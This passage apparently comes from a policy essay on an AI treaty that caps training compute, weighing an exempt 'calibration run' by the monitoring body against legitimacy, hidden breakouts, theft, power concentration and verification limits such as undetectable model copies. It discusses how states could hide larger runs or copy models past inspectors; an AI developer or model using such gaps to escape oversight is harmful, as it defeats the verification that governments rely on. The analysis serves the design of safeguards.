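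Companies forbidden to train above the cap will ask why the inspectors are allowed to. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that a global institution's legitimacy is in serious doubt when it persistently and grossly departs from its own procedures and goals. By this standard, disclosure can answer much of the companies' objection, because a training run departs from the monitoring body's procedures if it is secret but not if it falls under an exception that every member read before signing.

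Disclosure cannot establish that a training run was necessary, because the monitoring body decides what to publish and wants permission for its next run. People with nothing to gain from the run have to judge whether it was necessary.

Research on trade agreements suggests that using an exception should also carry a penalty. Escape clauses let a government suspend a promise when it comes under heavy pressure at home. In a 2001 paper, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner found that these clauses can make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that a government faces some penalty each time it uses one. A monitoring body that used an exception could lose part of the following year's allowance. The comparison is loose, since nobody could compensate the world for a stolen model the way a country hurt by a tariff can be compensated.

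#### A hidden breakout

The calibration run would use less than 1% of the computing used for Grok 4, so it would not be much of a breakout by itself. A rival has more reason to fear that the exempt site will hide a larger run, or that one country's engineers will learn techniques there and take them home. The body can publish its plan and chip count so the rival knows what to look for, but the rival can verify those figures only with its own inspectors and meters.

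Governments often refuse that kind of access. Daley summarises work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes weaknesses it could exploit later. A calibration run raises a similar problem. To show what developers will soon be able to do, the team must use the best methods available, and American companies probably have many of those. Chinese inspectors who read the training code might learn them, so the US government might prefer a run that uses only published methods, even though everyone would learn less from it about what developers will soon be able to do.

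Daley's answer is "filterability", which means designing checks to reveal whether a party complied and as little else as possible. Inspectors could, for instance, confirm the FLOP total without seeing the code. Nobody has shown that this works against a determined state. Filterability would also leave the rival unsure whether the team's methods were as good as claimed, and what the result means depends largely on those methods.

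#### Theft

Disclosure can make theft easier, because a spy who learns the address and timetable of the run knows where to go and when. The body can safely publish its security standard and the test results, but not the details of its defences. Governments that want more assurance need to test those defences themselves.

For sensitive tests, Daley suggests a panel trusted by both sides that would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and say how uncertain they are. If American and Chinese specialists both tried to break into the site before training began, they would probably find some weaknesses. A failed attempt would prove less, since either government might save its best attack for later.

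#### Concentration of power

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that an unrestricted race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument supports a ban but does little to justify exempting the body that enforces it. Their proposed safeguards are more useful for designing an exemption: control by several governments, narrow powers and openness.

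Openness lets the public see how the body used its power, but outsiders can take that power away only if they control the budget, the chips and who serves as Director-General. Under the draft, the United States and China control the budget and the appointment, and may also be able to disable the chips remotely. These controls protect each country from the other. A government in Brazil or India might see them as concentrating power in two countries, and would have reason to ask for a vote on each exempt run and its own observers at the site.

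The body's advice on the cap also needs a check, so a separate panel should review the results of its run before the council changes the cap. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, and other groups to try to keep the limits in place after they are no longer needed. Both will want to influence how the body interprets its run.

Some critics will never be satisfied with the evidence. According to Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, opponents of a nuclear test ban used real technical doubts to keep demanding more certainty. Governments can make this tactic harder to use by agreeing before the first training run which evidence will be enough.

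### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Weapons inspectors mostly look for bulky objects. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray it. The calibration model, by contrast, would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who watch the team destroy its drives can confirm that those copies are gone, but not whether others exist. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Discovering a theft at the deletion ceremony would also be too late to serve as a warning.

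A copied model leaves nothing missing, so access before and during the run matters more than any ceremony afterwards.

A trained model also remains useful after it has answered the question. The run is most valuable if the model proves dangerous, because the council then learns that the cap will soon be too high, but a dangerous model is also the one most worth stealing. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control inference as well as training. A treaty that only caps training would have no rules for such a model, so the permission for the run has to include them, including who may use the model and for which tests.

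The danger from the first few runs is limited, because anyone can already download models trained with about this much computing. A calibration model would be more dangerous than those only to the extent that training methods had improved. The risk grows as methods improve, which is also when the body has most reason to repeat the experiment.

The results would go out of date much faster than those from the older cases. Data from the Idaho reactor were still useful to the NRC years after the tests, because the physics of cooling had not changed. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a run at three times the cap gives a year's warning, counted from the day the team chooses its methods. Three months' notice, a month of training and two months of tests would use up half of that year before the report came out. The team would need a run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to give a full year's warning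 from the day of publication.

One discovery could also make the result obsolete at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size could let developers working at the cap overtake the calibration model. The draft's restrictions on research would make such a discovery less likely.

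If progress continues at close to its present rate, the body would need a new run every year or so. The treaty would then need to provide for a standing programme, with a permanent site and staff whose jobs depend on it. The council could save time by approving the site, the security rules and the yearly allowance in advance, but it should still vote on each run. Otherwise the programme would gradually become a small laboratory for training forbidden models.

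Daley sees a deeper difference in what each side hopes to gain. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough parity and knew that each could destroy the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly has no similar reason to accept limits, or to let a joint body learn what its best methods can do. It might find even a perfectly supervised calibration run unacceptable.
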